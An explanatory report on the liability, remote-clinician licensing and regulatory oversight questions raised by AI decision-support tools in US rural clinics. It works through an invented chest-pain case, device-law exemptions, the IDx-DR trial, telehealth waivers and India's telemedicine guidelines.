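# AI-assisted care in rural clinics: liability, the licensing of remote clinicians and the oversight of decision-support tools

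## A rural clinic, an AI tool and the rules that apply

In AI-assisted rural care, on-site staff, often nurse practitioners, work with physicians elsewhere and with software that helps diagnose or treat patients. The software is usually a decision-support tool, which gives a clinician a suggestion, ranking or warning about a particular patient but leaves the decision to the clinician. A newer kind, autonomous clinical AI, diagnoses, treats or prescribes without a clinician reviewing the individual case first. No single law covers all of this, so a clinic must follow the separate rules that courts and lawmakers wrote for injuries, professionals and medical devices.

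This invented case raises questions of liability, the licensing of remote clinicians and the oversight of decision-support tools. A man of 58 comes to a rural clinic with chest pain. The nurse practitioner on duty, who has graduate training and can diagnose and prescribe within limits that each state sets, takes a history, an electrocardiogram and a blood sample. She enters the results in a decision-support tool, which rates his risk of a heart attack as low. The nearest hospital with a cardiologist is ninety minutes away by road. She calls a physician in another state, who looks at the results over a video link, asks the patient a few questions and agrees with the rating. The patient goes home. He has a heart attack that night and survives with lasting heart damage.

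The patient could sue four parties: the nurse practitioner who sent him home, the physician who endorsed that decision, the clinic, and the developer, which is the company that designed and supplied the tool. The physician is a remote clinician, meaning a licensed professional who treats or advises on a patient from another place. The clinic employs the nurse practitioner and uses the physician as an independent contractor. It is also the tool's deployer because it chose to put the tool into use.

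### Compensation, licensing and device approval

Under compensation law, a court decides whether anyone must pay the patient. The two relevant branches are malpractice liability, which requires a clinician or facility to compensate a patient harmed by care below the professional standard, and product liability, which requires a maker to compensate people harmed by a defective product.

Licensing law concerns people. State boards license nurses and physicians, and state law sets each profession's scope of practice, meaning the clinical acts its members may perform and under whose supervision. A board can suspend or revoke a licence after a bad outcome, but it does not compensate the patient.

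In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a maker may sell a medical device. Software can be a medical device, although some decision-support software needs no FDA review. The common route to market is a clearance known as 510(k). AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* explains that this clearance means a device is substantially equivalent to existing products, which does not prove that patients do better. The study behind that article, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), reports that three of the 1,357 AI devices the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025 had been tested on patient outcomes. The researchers searched published papers and trial registrations, so they could have missed unpublished company trials, which a clinic could not have read either.

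The same visit can be judged differently under each body of law. A physician who isn't licensed in the patient's state may give excellent advice, a licensed one may be careless, and a cleared tool may be wrong about a particular patient.

### What the patient would have to prove

A malpractice claim is a claim of negligence. The patient must prove four elements, which *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* lists as duty, breach, causation and loss (American lawyers usually call loss "damage" or "damages").

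Duty means that the defendant owed this patient professional care. The nurse practitioner plainly did. The physician might deny owing a duty, but that argument would probably fail. Hall, in *Adaptation of Tort Law to Modern Health Care Delivery*, describes a "hair trigger" in the older cases, where courts found a treatment relationship even if a provider had discussed a patient only briefly, or only with a colleague. Most states require such a relationship, while a minority find a duty wherever the adviser could foresee that careless advice would cause harm. A physician who questioned the patient over video would find it hard to deny a duty under either approach.

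Breach means care below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent professional would have done in the circumstances. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, revised its statement of that standard. The new wording, given in epocrates' *Malpractice* (2025), compares a provider's care, skill and knowledge with what counts as competent among comparable providers in "the same or similar circumstances". Customary practice still counts, but a jury may find the custom itself inadequate. The Institute's statements are not binding in a state until its courts or legislature adopt them. The phrase "similar circumstances" is important for a clinic with no cardiologist or scanner, because the comparison is with a competent nurse practitioner in that position.

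The tool complicates the question of breach whether a clinician follows its recommendation or ignores it. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a 2026 white paper from SAGES, a surgeons' society, raises the questions of whether a surgeon is negligent for following a flawed recommendation and whether the surgeon would have been negligent for ignoring a better one. The nurse practitioner's case presents the same difficulty, except that a physician also told her the rating was right.

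Causation means that the breach produced the harm. The defendants can argue that the hospital is so far away that an ambulance sent at once would still have arrived too late to save the heart muscle, or that the hospital would also have discharged him. Some states relax the causation requirement through a doctrine called lost chance, which lets a patient recover damages for a reduced probability of a better outcome. The American Law Institute's *Torts* volume on medical malpractice has a section on it. Damage is the simplest element in this case, since the patient has a weakened heart, medical bills and lost wages.

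Many legal systems outside the United States also make fault the starting point for liability. *High-reward, high-risk technologies* describes regimes in which the victim must show a practitioner's fault, a harm, and a direct and immediate causal link between them.

A court would judge the nurse practitioner and the physician separately. Hall, who helped to draft the Institute's text, writes that courts take a "highly compartmentalized view" of shared responsibility, in which neither professional is liable for the other's mistake unless one of them supervises or controls the other. Hall criticizes this view because bad outcomes often come from poor system design or from several small errors that reinforce each other. The chest-pain case fits that description, because the tool's rating reassured both clinicians and each one's agreement made the other less likely to look again.

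The clinic's liability depends partly on whom it employs. Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, an employer is liable for its employees' negligence within the scope of their work, so if the nurse practitioner was negligent, the clinic is liable too, even if its managers did nothing wrong. The doctrine does not cover an independent contractor such as the physician. *The law code of ChatGPT and artificial intelligence* describes an alternative, apparent authority, which applies when a patient reasonably believes that the contractor acts for the facility. A patient who sees a doctor on the clinic's own screen could easily believe that. The clinic may also be directly liable for its own conduct, and the patient would point to how it chose the tool, trained staff to use it and checked its results.

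In a claim against the developer, the patient would try to show that the product was defective, and the clinicians' conduct would matter mainly as a rival explanation of the harm. This claim is harder to win in practice, and case law is sparse. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Neel Guha and Michelle Mello, Stanford HAI, 2024) explains the difficulty. Courts have hesitated to apply product liability to software because it is not a tangible object. Most states require the patient to show that a reasonable, safer alternative design existed and that the injury was foreseeable, which is difficult for someone who cannot see inside the model. For certain devices that have passed FDA review, federal law overrides state injury claims altogether, a doctrine known as preemption.

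### What is particular to rural care

Clinicians are scarce. The federal government designates a primary care shortage area where there are at least 3,500 people for each provider, or 3,000 in high-need communities, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The number of these areas rose from 7,718 at the end of 2024 to 8,467 a year later. KFF's *Primary Care Health Professional Shortage Areas (HPSAs)* reports that 92.3 million people lived in them at the end of 2025, with about 48% of the need met and 15,604 more practitioners required. By May 2026 the population had reached 106 million, according to the National Governors Association's *Governors’ Policy Actions in Rural Health Workforce*, which also cites a federal projection of a shortage of 141,160 physicians by 2038. Rural communities account for 63.6% of the shortage areas. They have about 18% of the population, but fewer than 10% of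 US physicians practise there, according to the National Rural Health Association's *Rural Healthcare Workforce* (2026).

Nurse practitioners and physician assistants have made up for much of the shortage of rural physicians. According to the National Rural Health Association, the number of rural nurse practitioners quadrupled over twenty years and the number of rural physician assistants tripled. In 2022, 7.8% of US counties had no primary care physician. The most senior person in a rural clinic is therefore often a nurse practitioner. Whether she may act alone or needs a physician's supervision on paper affects both her licence and who is responsible for her mistakes.

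Specialists are even further away. The American Hospital Association (2026) gives about 30 "physicians or specialists" per 100,000 people in rural areas, compared with 263 in urban ones. The rural figure is so low that it probably counts only specialists. This shortage is why the invented case involves a video call across a state line.

Small facilities also have few people who understand software. Laurence Coman, whose company Avo sells AI tools to about 30 rural hospitals, describes hospitals where the only biller may also do the IT work. Coman has a commercial interest in this account, but independent researchers describe much the same thing.

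### How rural facilities use AI, and the evidence that it helps

The best figures are for hospitals, all of which are likely to have more equipment and staff than a clinic with one nurse practitioner. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), from the federal health-technology office, ASTP/ONC, reports a 2024 survey that about half of US acute care hospitals answered. In the report, "predictive AI" means models, such as the chest-pain tool, that produce a risk score or classification inside the electronic health record. A critical access hospital is a very small, remote hospital with its own federal designation. The last three columns show the share of AI-using hospitals that checked most or all of their models on their own data.

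| Hospitals, 2024 | Use predictive AI | Check accuracy | Check bias | Monitor after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 81% | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Rural | 56% | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Critical access | 50% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Part of a larger system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |

Whether a hospital belongs to a system appears to matter more than where it is. Independent hospitals are less than half as likely to use these models as hospitals in a system. Those that do use them usually have not tested most of them on their own patients.

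Brian Whitacre, an economist at Oklahoma State University, analysed the 2023 round of the same survey. According to KGOU's *AI use is growing in healthcare* (2026), he found that rural hospitals were less likely than urban ones to use predictive AI for clinical decisions or treatment recommendations, but equally likely to use it for billing. Rural hospitals were almost twice as likely to take models from their health-record vendor as to build their own or hire another developer. For many small facilities, the choice of tool therefore followed from a record system they had chosen years earlier. Adoption has surely risen since 2023. Staff shortages are one reason. Carlo Hallak, a physician at a New Mexico hospital that serves a largely rural area, told TechTarget in 2026 that the hospital had bought a clinical AI platform because "we're never going to have enough nurses."

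It is much less clear whether patients do better. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that leading models now score higher than most physicians on structured clinical evaluations, but that nearly half of clinical AI studies still use simulated scenarios. There is even less evidence from rural care. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* (Brown and Davis, 2025) screened 2,601 papers published since 2010 and found 26 that dealt with AI, or the data systems for it, in rural American care. Of the 14 that concerned predictive models, four reached any stage of deployment and two tested a model in a clinical trial. None of the 26 examined generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and automatic note-taking. The search ended in April 2025, so the review omits later research.

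Their most useful finding for the chest-pain case concerns accuracy. Only two studies compared urban and rural patients directly, and where they found a significant difference, the models did better on the urban patients. Two more studies compared rural results with previously published figures, found significant differences, and recommended models built for particular regions and populations. Four studies are limited evidence, but there is a plausible explanation. Developers train most models on patients of large urban hospitals, whose illnesses, ages and treatment may differ from those of rural patients. A rural clinic also sees too few patients to notice quickly that its risk scores are too low.

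Rural residents are divided over AI in their care. For *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution*, published by KFF Health News in August 2026, Arielle Zionts and Darius Tahir interviewed six people in Hot Springs, South Dakota, a city of about 3,400 where more advanced care is at least an hour's drive away. The interviewees named cost, or long waits caused by staff shortages, as the biggest problem in rural care, and several did not want AI as the remedy. Tara Haffner worried about mistakes and wanted care to stay between patient and doctor. Doug Nikkila, a heavy equipment operator, thought AI could help in nursing homes by reminding staff of overdue care or detecting falls. Six interviews in one town are too few to show how common either view is.

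The clinical side was more positive about AI, mostly for paperwork. Phillip Mues, who oversees technology at a hospital and clinic in Valentine, Nebraska, said that AI note-taking had reduced burnout, citing surveys of clinicians before and after it was introduced, and that most patients allowed the recording. He did not think AI could save enough money to keep a failing rural hospital open. Qian Huang, who studies rural health at East Tennessee State University, warned that staff who already do three jobs have no time for training, internet connections may be too slow, and tools that work in cities may not work elsewhere. Carrie Henning-Smith, a rural health researcher, objected in WBHM's *Dr. Oz pushes AI avatars as a fix for rural health care* to treating rural populations as "guinea pigs". Many states nonetheless plan to spend part of a $50 billion federal rural health fund on AI.

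### Three kinds of gap

People who write about AI in medicine often complain of a legal gap, and they mean at least three different things by it.

Sometimes no statute or court decision settles a question. Lawyers can then only argue from analogy until a legislature or a court makes a rule. There is almost no rule on how far a nurse practitioner may rely on a low rating that a physician has confirmed. The National Rural Health Association says in a policy paper on AI that liability for AI-influenced harm is largely unresolved, and that the problem is worse where clinics have little access to legal counsel.

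Sometimes two rules conflict. Suppose the FDA had cleared the chest-pain tool for use by physicians only, while state law let the nurse practitioner diagnose chest pain without a physician present. Both rules would be clear and have sensible purposes, but she could not tell from them whether she may use the tool alone. Someone with authority over both would have to decide which prevails.

A small clinic sometimes cannot carry out even a clear rule. Guidance that the American Hospital Association (2026) published with Microsoft recommends that rural hospitals govern AI through a team with clinical, operational, legal, cybersecurity, informatics and patient members. The guidance is not binding, but if a law required such a team, a clinic with five employees could not comply. Local testing raises the same problem. In the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI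 for accuracy and bias, study says*, the researcher Paige Nong and colleagues suggest that hospitals skip it because of cost, a lack of technical capacity or the belief that nobody requires it. More legislation would not help much, because the clinic needs money, staff or a larger organisation to do the testing for it.

An unwelcome result is not a gap in any of these senses. If the patient loses because he cannot prove that an earlier transfer would have saved his heart muscle, negligence law covers his claim, and the dispute is about whether the result is a good one.

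## United States to 2023: licences tied to the patient's location, and software exempted from device law

The physician who joined the chest-pain visit by video was in another state. American licensing law treats a remote clinician as practising wherever the patient is at the time of the visit, so a licence from the physician's own state was not enough. The European Union instead treats the clinician as practising in their home country.

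### Why the patient's location decides

The main reason for the rule is enforcement. *A Guide to the Essentials of a Modern Medical Practice Act*, a template for state legislatures from the Federation of State Medical Boards, places the practice of medicine where the patient is so that "the full resources of the state" can protect that patient. A board can demand records from a physician it has licensed, hold a hearing and take the licence away. It has much less power over one it has not licensed, and a patient harmed in Nebraska might have to complain to officials in Massachusetts. Critics suspect the rule is also meant to shield local physicians from competition. That may explain some of the resistance to change in cities, but it explains less in a county that has no physician.

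The rule is hardest on specialists who see a few patients in each of many states. Two specialists and three New Jersey residents sued over it, and in August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against them in *MacDonald v. President of the New Jersey State Board of Medical Examiners*, in an opinion by Hardiman (2026). One plaintiff, Shannon MacDonald, a radiation oncologist in Massachusetts, treated a boy for a rare cancer when he was 18 months old. He is now a teenager in New Jersey and needs a scan every year, and he and his father want to discuss any new finding with her by video. She would need a New Jersey licence to do so. The plaintiffs put the fees at $550 and the average wait at three months. According to News From The States, they agreed that licensing protects patients, but called the process an undue burden on specialists already licensed elsewhere on much the same conditions.

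The court accepted part of their argument but upheld the law. Hardiman wrote that a physician's advice is speech, and that New Jersey regulates speech by its content when it requires a licence to give a diagnosis. The court rejected the state's reply that medicine is mostly conduct and that any limit on speech was incidental. Courts normally apply "strict scrutiny", the most demanding constitutional test, to laws that regulate speech by its content. Here the court applied a milder test, which the law passed, because it found that the law fitted a long regulatory tradition. The decision binds lower federal courts in only a few states, so a court elsewhere could still give the speech argument more weight.

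### Consultation and telehealth registration

Most states make an exception for consultation, in which an outside physician advises a local clinician who remains in charge of the patient. Arkansas exempts out-of-state specialists who provide only episodic consultations, and services that are not available in the state. California exempts an outside practitioner who consults with a California-licensed one, provided that the outsider does not have ultimate authority over the patient's care. The Federation's template also exempts physicians from other states who briefly give emergency treatment.

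The physician in the chest-pain case would probably rely on the consultation exception, and might fail. The physician's contract with the clinic suggests regular work rather than an occasional favour to a colleague. Some states also limit the exception to advice between physicians, and here a nurse practitioner asked for the advice. If she would have sent the patient to hospital but deferred to the physician, the physician was doing more than consulting. The two clinicians would have opposing interests after a bad outcome, because the physician would stress that she was in charge in order to stay within the exception, and the same evidence would help the patient's lawyer to blame her.

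Other states offer a limited permission for remote care. Florida, for example, has since 2019 let out-of-state clinicians register to treat Florida patients by telehealth without a full Florida licence. The American Medical Association lists such registries as one of several newer models. Another is reciprocity, in which neighbours such as Virginia, Maryland and the District of Columbia give each other's licensees a quicker route to a full licence. In April 2022, however, Alabama abolished its special licence for telemedicine across state lines.

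In New Jersey, for example, a physician who has no licence and fits no exception can face criminal as well as civil penalties. A malpractice insurer may also refuse to cover unlicensed work, so a patient could win a judgment that nobody can pay.

### Two compacts, two designs

A licensure compact is an agreement among states that makes it easier for a professional licensed in one state to practise in the others. The compact for physicians gives them a faster way to get separate state licences, though it is widely mistaken for a national licence. Its text, IMLCC's *Interstate Medical Licensure Compact* (2015), repeats the rule that practice occurs where the patient is.

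A physician must first qualify. The requirements include:

- a degree from a recognised medical school, completed residency training and specialty certification
- a pass in each part of the national licensing examination within three attempts
- a full licence in a member state
- no criminal conviction, no past discipline against a medical licence, no suspension of the right to prescribe controlled drugs and no active investigation

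About 80% of US physicians meet these criteria, according to the IMLCC, the commission that runs the compact. The others can still apply to each state in the ordinary way.

The physician then names a "state of principal license". This must be a member state where the physician already has a full licence and also lives, does at least a quarter of his or her work, or has an employer. If no state meets any of those tests, the physician can name the state of residence for federal income tax. That state's board checks the physician's record and fingerprints and issues a letter of qualification. The physician chooses further member states and pays each one's fee. Those boards accept the first board's checks of education, training and examinations, and each issues its own full licence. The plaintiffs in the New Jersey case said this route cost $700 and took "weeks", which made it faster than the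 ordinary route but no cheaper.

Each board controls the licence it issued, so a physician with licences in six states answers to six boards, but the compact links their decisions. If the principal state suspends or revokes its licence, the physician's licences in all other member states automatically take the same status, and later reinstatement by the principal state does not restore them. If a different member state suspends or revokes a licence, all the others are suspended for 90 days while their boards investigate. Any board may also treat another board's findings as conclusive. One serious complaint from a rural clinic could therefore stop a remote physician's work in every compact state.

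The compact began operating in April 2017 and had 37 states, the District of Columbia and Guam by early 2025. North Carolina joined from January 2026, and the North Carolina Medical Board stresses that its traditional application remains open. The federal rural health fund has since given more states a reason to join by rewarding membership. In an early count, the AMA found more than 63,000 licences for about 15,000 physicians, or roughly four each. Four licences can help a telehealth company cover a region but are far from enough for national practice.

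Unlike physicians, registered nurses can hold one multistate licence under the Nurse Licensure Compact, which began in 2000 and took its present form in 2018. The licence is open to nurses who live in a member state and lets them work in every other member state, in person or remotely, with no further application or fee. The nurse must follow the practice laws of the state where the patient is. That state can withdraw the nurse's right to practise there, but only the home state can revoke the licence itself. About 40 states had joined by the end of 2023.

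The nurse compact would be of limited help to the nurse practitioner in the chest-pain case, because it covers registered and practical nursing and would not let her diagnose and prescribe in another state. A separate compact for advanced practice nurses needs seven member states to take effect and had not reached that number by the end of 2023.

### How a small hospital vets a remote physician

To treat a hospital's patients, a physician needs privileges from the hospital as well as a state licence. Privileges are permission to provide particular services there, and the hospital grants them after checking the physician's training and record. Before 2011, Medicare's rules required a hospital's own medical staff to examine and verify each practitioner's credentials before its governing body could decide (Federal Register, 2011). This was hard for small hospitals that used telemedicine. A hospital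 with three physicians might have had to vet dozens of remote radiologists, most of whom a larger hospital had already vetted.

The 2011 rule (42 CFR 485.616 for critical access hospitals) lets a small hospital rely on a distant hospital's decision about a physician if the two have a written agreement that meets certain conditions. Administrators call this credentialing by proxy. Credentialing Resource Center's *Sharing privileging information for telemedicine* (2016) lists two of the conditions: the distant hospital must participate in Medicare, and it must have granted the physician privileges itself and supply a current list of them. The physician also needs a licence that the small hospital's state has issued or recognises. The current text in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, lets a critical access hospital rely in a similar way on a telemedicine company that is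 not a hospital.

The small hospital's own governing body must still grant the privileges, according to ACHC (2022), a body that accredits hospitals. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) also requires the small hospital to report to the distant hospital, at a minimum, every adverse event that results from the remote physician's services and every complaint it receives about that physician. This reporting is probably the most useful part of the arrangement. A hospital that sees a remote cardiologist's work twice a month will not notice a pattern of errors, but a distant hospital that receives reports from twenty such places might.

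No comparable rule exists for AI tools. A critical access hospital that buys a risk score has no federal procedure for adopting a larger hospital's evaluation of the tool, and no larger hospital has a duty to evaluate it or collect reports of its errors. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries connected with medical devices, but that duty does not cover software outside the legal definition of a device. Two hospitals can make their own arrangement, but an independent hospital may have no partner.

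The analogy between a physician and a tool is limited. A cardiologist who is competent in Denver is very likely competent on a video link to a town three hours away, but a model that is accurate on Denver's patients may be less accurate on the town's. The few direct comparisons that Brown and Davis found suggest this. Credentialing by proxy for AI would therefore need at least a small check on local patients. The existing rule is also for hospitals, so a free-standing clinic like the one in the chest-pain case would need a separate rule.

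### The Cures Act and its four criteria

The gap in reporting exists because Congress decided that some decision-support software is not a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that section 3060(a) of the 21st Century Cures Act, enacted on 13 December 2016, changed the definition of a device. Congress had written the earlier definition decades before with physical products in mind, but it could also cover software that analyses patient information. Developers argued that an electronic textbook or drug-interaction chart did not need FDA oversight, and Congress largely agreed.

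A decision-support tool escapes the definition only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an electrocardiograph.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
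3. It supports a health care professional, or makes recommendations to one, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that the developer does not intend the professional to rely primarily on the software.

Whether the chest-pain tool is a device depends heavily on its design. If it reads the electrical trace from the patient's electrocardiogram, it fails the first criterion and is a device. If the nurse practitioner reads the trace herself and types in her finding with the patient's age and blood results, the tool may pass. It meets the third criterion because she is a health care professional, but an app that gave the same rating to the patient would not. The fourth criterion is the hardest for modern AI to meet. The nurse practitioner can check how a tool adds up points from a published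 scale, but a model that combines hundreds of variables into a "low risk" rating may give her nothing she could check.

Congress left words such as "pattern" and "basis" for the FDA to interpret, and the agency read them strictly in 2022 and more generously in 2026. Under either reading, the developer first decides whether its own software is exempt. It does not have to apply for an exemption, and the FDA may never look at the tool unless a complaint or the company's advertising draws its attention. A clinic therefore cannot look up an exempt tool in a federal list. Congress did allow the FDA to return a type of decision-support software to device regulation, through a formal process with public comment, if the agency finds that serious harm to health is reasonably likely.

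The weak point of the fourth criterion is that it concerns what the developer intends and what the software makes possible, not what happens in the clinic. The same tool is exempt whether it is used by a cardiologist with time to examine the reasons for a rating and disagree, or by a nurse practitioner alone with a full waiting room, who may have neither the time nor the specialist training to judge those reasons.

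The exemption also affects liability. Congress exempted the software on the premise that a professional would check its advice, and a patient's lawyer can use that premise against a professional who did not. The developer of an exempt tool has no FDA approval to support an argument that federal law overrides a patient's claim. This helps the patient little if the court will not treat the software as a product.

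### IDx-DR, a device that makes the diagnosis

Some software, by design, does not meet the Cures Act criteria for exemption from device law. One example is IDx-DR, which detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the small blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness but often has no early symptoms. People with diabetes need regular eye examinations, but many rural patients live far from anyone who can do one. IDx-DR analyses photographs of the retina that clinic staff take with a special camera. It reports either that the patient has more than mild disease and should see an eye specialist, or that the patient should be tested again in a year. Because no specialist reads the image first, IDx-DR is autonomous clinical AI. In 2018 it became the first such diagnostic system that the FDA authorised in any field of medicine.

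*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of the device in its intended setting, primary care clinics. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy. It had ten sites, according to the developer, Digital Diagnostics, which now sells the device as LumineticsCore. Clinic staff took the photographs after standard training. Specialist photographers then took more detailed images of the same patients, and expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded them. The researchers compared the device's results with those grades.

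Abràmoff and colleagues set the thresholds in advance. They report a sensitivity of 87.2% against a threshold of 85%, which means that the device detected about 87 of every 100 people who had more than mild disease. The 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be somewhat below the threshold. Specificity, the share of people without such disease whom the device correctly cleared, was 90.7% against a threshold of 82.5%. The device could produce a result for 96.1% of patients.

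Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people with diabetes, of whom 100 have more than mild disease, and gets usable photographs of them all. At the trial's rates, the device would find 87 of the 100 and miss 13. It would also refer about 84 people unnecessarily, nearly half of all referrals. An unnecessary referral wastes an afternoon in a city, but in a remote county it may mean a day's travel and lost pay, and some patients will not go. The 13 missed patients would be wrongly told they were clear, though without the device they might not have been examined.

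The trial measured agreement with expert graders and did not follow patients to see whether fewer lost their sight. Its lead author, Michael Abràmoff, also founded the company that made the device, although the thresholds set in advance and the outside reading centre reduced the room for bias. Equipment is also an obstacle for small clinics. A later trial, *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (2024), tested an improved version in primary care with a cheaper handheld camera, whose pictures have lower contrast and cover less of the retina.

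The developer said it would accept responsibility for the device's wrong diagnoses, which the law did not require, and it carried malpractice insurance to cover them. In 2019 the AMA adopted a similar policy that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for misdiagnosis and insure against it. There is a good argument for this, because a primary care clinician who buys the device because she cannot read retinal images is in no position to catch its errors, whereas the developer can measure the error rate and include the expected cost in the price.

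But the promise was voluntary, and neither it nor the AMA's policy binds other developers. Such a promise covers a wrong result from proper use, and would not normally cover a clinic that used the device on a patient it was not approved for, or that received a correct referral and never booked the appointment. It would not help the chest-pain patient, because his nurse practitioner used a decision-support tool, and the tool's developer can say that the decision was hers.

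### The pandemic waivers and what remains of them

In March 2020, governments suspended many of the rules that had limited the use of remote care. They issued separate waivers for licensing, payment and prescribing, and the three sets of waivers have had very different outcomes.

#### Licensing

The states issued the licensing waivers, and New Jersey's were fairly typical. According to the plaintiffs in Hardiman's case, a physician without a New Jersey licence could treat existing patients there remotely for any condition, and new patients for COVID-19. The state also waived application fees and let qualified applicants obtain a temporary licence within 24 hours. Most states ended such measures in 2021 and 2022 as their own emergencies expired, and the federal emergency ended in May 2023. A patient's regular video visits with a specialist in another state could then become illegal.

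#### Medicare payment

Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people, used to pay for little telehealth. Congress has extended the waivers of those payment limits, but only temporarily each time. KFF's *What to Know About Medicare Coverage of Telehealth* (2026) sets out the old and current rules.

| Medicare telehealth | Before March 2020 | Until 31 December 2027 |
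|---|---|---|
| Where patients live | Mostly rural areas | Anywhere |
| Where they are during the visit | An approved site, such as a clinic | Anywhere, including home |
| Technology | Two-way video | Video or telephone |
| Who may treat from a distance | Physicians and certain others | Anyone who can bill Medicare |
| Role of a rural health clinic | Host to the patient only | Host, or provider of the remote care |

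The share of eligible patients who used telehealth rose from 6.9% in the first quarter of 2020 to 46.7% in the second, but was down to 12.5% in the second quarter of 2025. Rural patients use it less than urban ones (19% against 26% in 2024), which KFF attributes partly to poor internet access.

Repeated short extensions have made Medicare payments for remote visits unreliable. Coverage of many services lapsed when the federal government shut down on 1 October 2025, and Congress restored it retroactively on 12 November. The Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health records that coverage lapsed again on 30 January 2026, before the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026 reinstated it and extended it to the end of 2027. During each lapse, clinics had to cancel remote visits or provide them without knowing whether Medicare would pay. A clinic with five employees is less able than a hospital system to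 bear that risk for six weeks.

If Congress does nothing before 2028, rural clinics will probably keep Medicare coverage for video links between a patient in the clinic and a physician elsewhere, which is roughly what Medicare covered before the pandemic. Medicare would stop covering most remote visits to patients at home. Rural health clinics would also lose the right to provide most remote care themselves, which CMS's *Rural Health Clinics & Federally Qualified Health Centers* (2026) confirms they have until 1 January 2028. Mental health care is the main exception, because Congress has permanently allowed it at home, by telephone if necessary, though a requirement for periodic in-person visits is due to begin in January 2028. Medicare has also permanently allowed physicians to supervise many procedures by live video, which is useful where the supervisor is two hours away.

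Medicare generally expects a remote clinician to be licensed in the state where the patient is, so even if Congress extends payment for a remote visit, state law may no longer allow it.

#### Prescribing controlled drugs

The prescribing waiver concerned drugs with a risk of abuse, which federal law ranks in schedules. Schedule II, which includes stimulants and strong opioids, has the tightest limits of the schedules that clinicians can ordinarily prescribe from. Since the Ryan Haight Act of 2008, a clinician has generally had to examine a patient in person before prescribing any controlled drug over the internet. Congress named the act after an 18-year-old who died from an overdose of Vicodin that a doctor had prescribed through an online pharmacy without ever examining him. The act has several exceptions, including one for clinicians with a special registration from the Drug Enforcement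 Administration (DEA), which the agency did not create for 18 years.

It suspended the examination requirement in March 2020 instead. DEA (2025) announced the fourth temporary extension of that waiver, to 31 December 2026, on the day the third was due to expire. The permanent rule, DEA's *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026), appeared on 2 December 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Temporary authority to prescribe by video continues until the end of 15 August 2027, and anyone who has applied for a registration by then may continue while the application is pending. The agency expects to open applications by 15 June, according to Kuntz's *Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule* (2026).

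There will be two registrations. The ordinary one covers Schedules III to V, which include many sleeping pills, benzodiazepines and buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction. The advanced one adds Schedule II and is open to seven specialties: psychiatry, hospice care, palliative care, long-term care, pediatrics, neurology and oncology. Family medicine, the specialty a rural patient is most likely to encounter, is not on the list. Kuntz reports that psychiatric nurse practitioners and physician assistants can qualify if they are certified in the specialty, and otherwise need an agreement with a registered physician. Each prescriber must also pay the DEA $55 for every state where patients are located, renew every three years, and comply with the laws of both the patient's state and their own.

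The final rule is considerably looser than the version the DEA proposed in January 2025. The agency dropped a requirement that a Schedule II prescriber be in the same state as the patient, which would have ruled out much specialist care for rural areas. It also dropped a 50% cap on the share of a clinician's Schedule II prescriptions issued by telemedicine. Patients can still receive buprenorphine for opioid addiction after a telephone call, which matters where video does not work (DEA, 2026). In return, prescribers must check several states' records of a patient's earlier prescriptions.

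A rural clinic may be able to avoid the new registration. The final rule does not change the Ryan Haight Act's other exceptions, and one of them applies when the patient is physically with another practitioner who is treating the patient and has a DEA registration in that state. A psychiatrist in a distant city could prescribe by video to a new patient sitting beside the clinic's nurse practitioner, provided that both clinicians hold the ordinary licences and registrations. If the patient were at home instead, the psychiatrist would need the new registration.

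## From 2020: India, China and other countries set limits on AI in remote care

On 25 March 2020, while American governments were suspending their rules on remote care, India issued its first, the *Telemedicine Practice Guidelines* (2020). They came from the Board of Governors in supersession of the Medical Council of India, which then regulated the country's doctors. Indian doctors had advised patients by telephone for years, but no law or guideline covered the practice, and a 2018 judgment of the Bombay High Court had raised doubts about its legitimacy. Shroff notes in *Education and Training for Ethical Practice of Telemedicine* that the government published the guidelines in its official gazette on 14 May 2020 as an amendment to the regulations on doctors' professional conduct, so a doctor who ignores them risks discipline.

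The guidelines cover the doctor's registration, the staff with the patient and the software in one document, whereas American law leaves these to separate authorities. China issued stricter rules two years later. Both countries rely on a professional to catch the software's mistakes, and researchers in Kenya and Nigeria have since tested how well clinicians do that.

### India: one registration for the whole country

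A doctor on any state register or the national register may treat patients anywhere in India by telemedicine, so the physician in the chest-pain case would not have needed a second licence there. Doctors who want to consult online must take a course within three years of its announcement. The guidelines do not cover patients abroad.

The main limits are on drugs, and they depend on the type of consultation and whether the doctor has recently seen the patient in person. In a first consultation by telephone or text, the doctor may prescribe only common medicines such as paracetamol and rehydration salts. A first consultation by video adds others, such as antifungal creams and drops for conjunctivitis. In a follow-up with the same doctor about the same condition, within six months of a visit in person, the doctor may also renew long-term drugs for diabetes or high blood pressure, or add a second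 drug. Doctors may not prescribe narcotics or certain other drugs in any remote consultation. American rules are looser here and allow doctors to prescribe stimulants by video.

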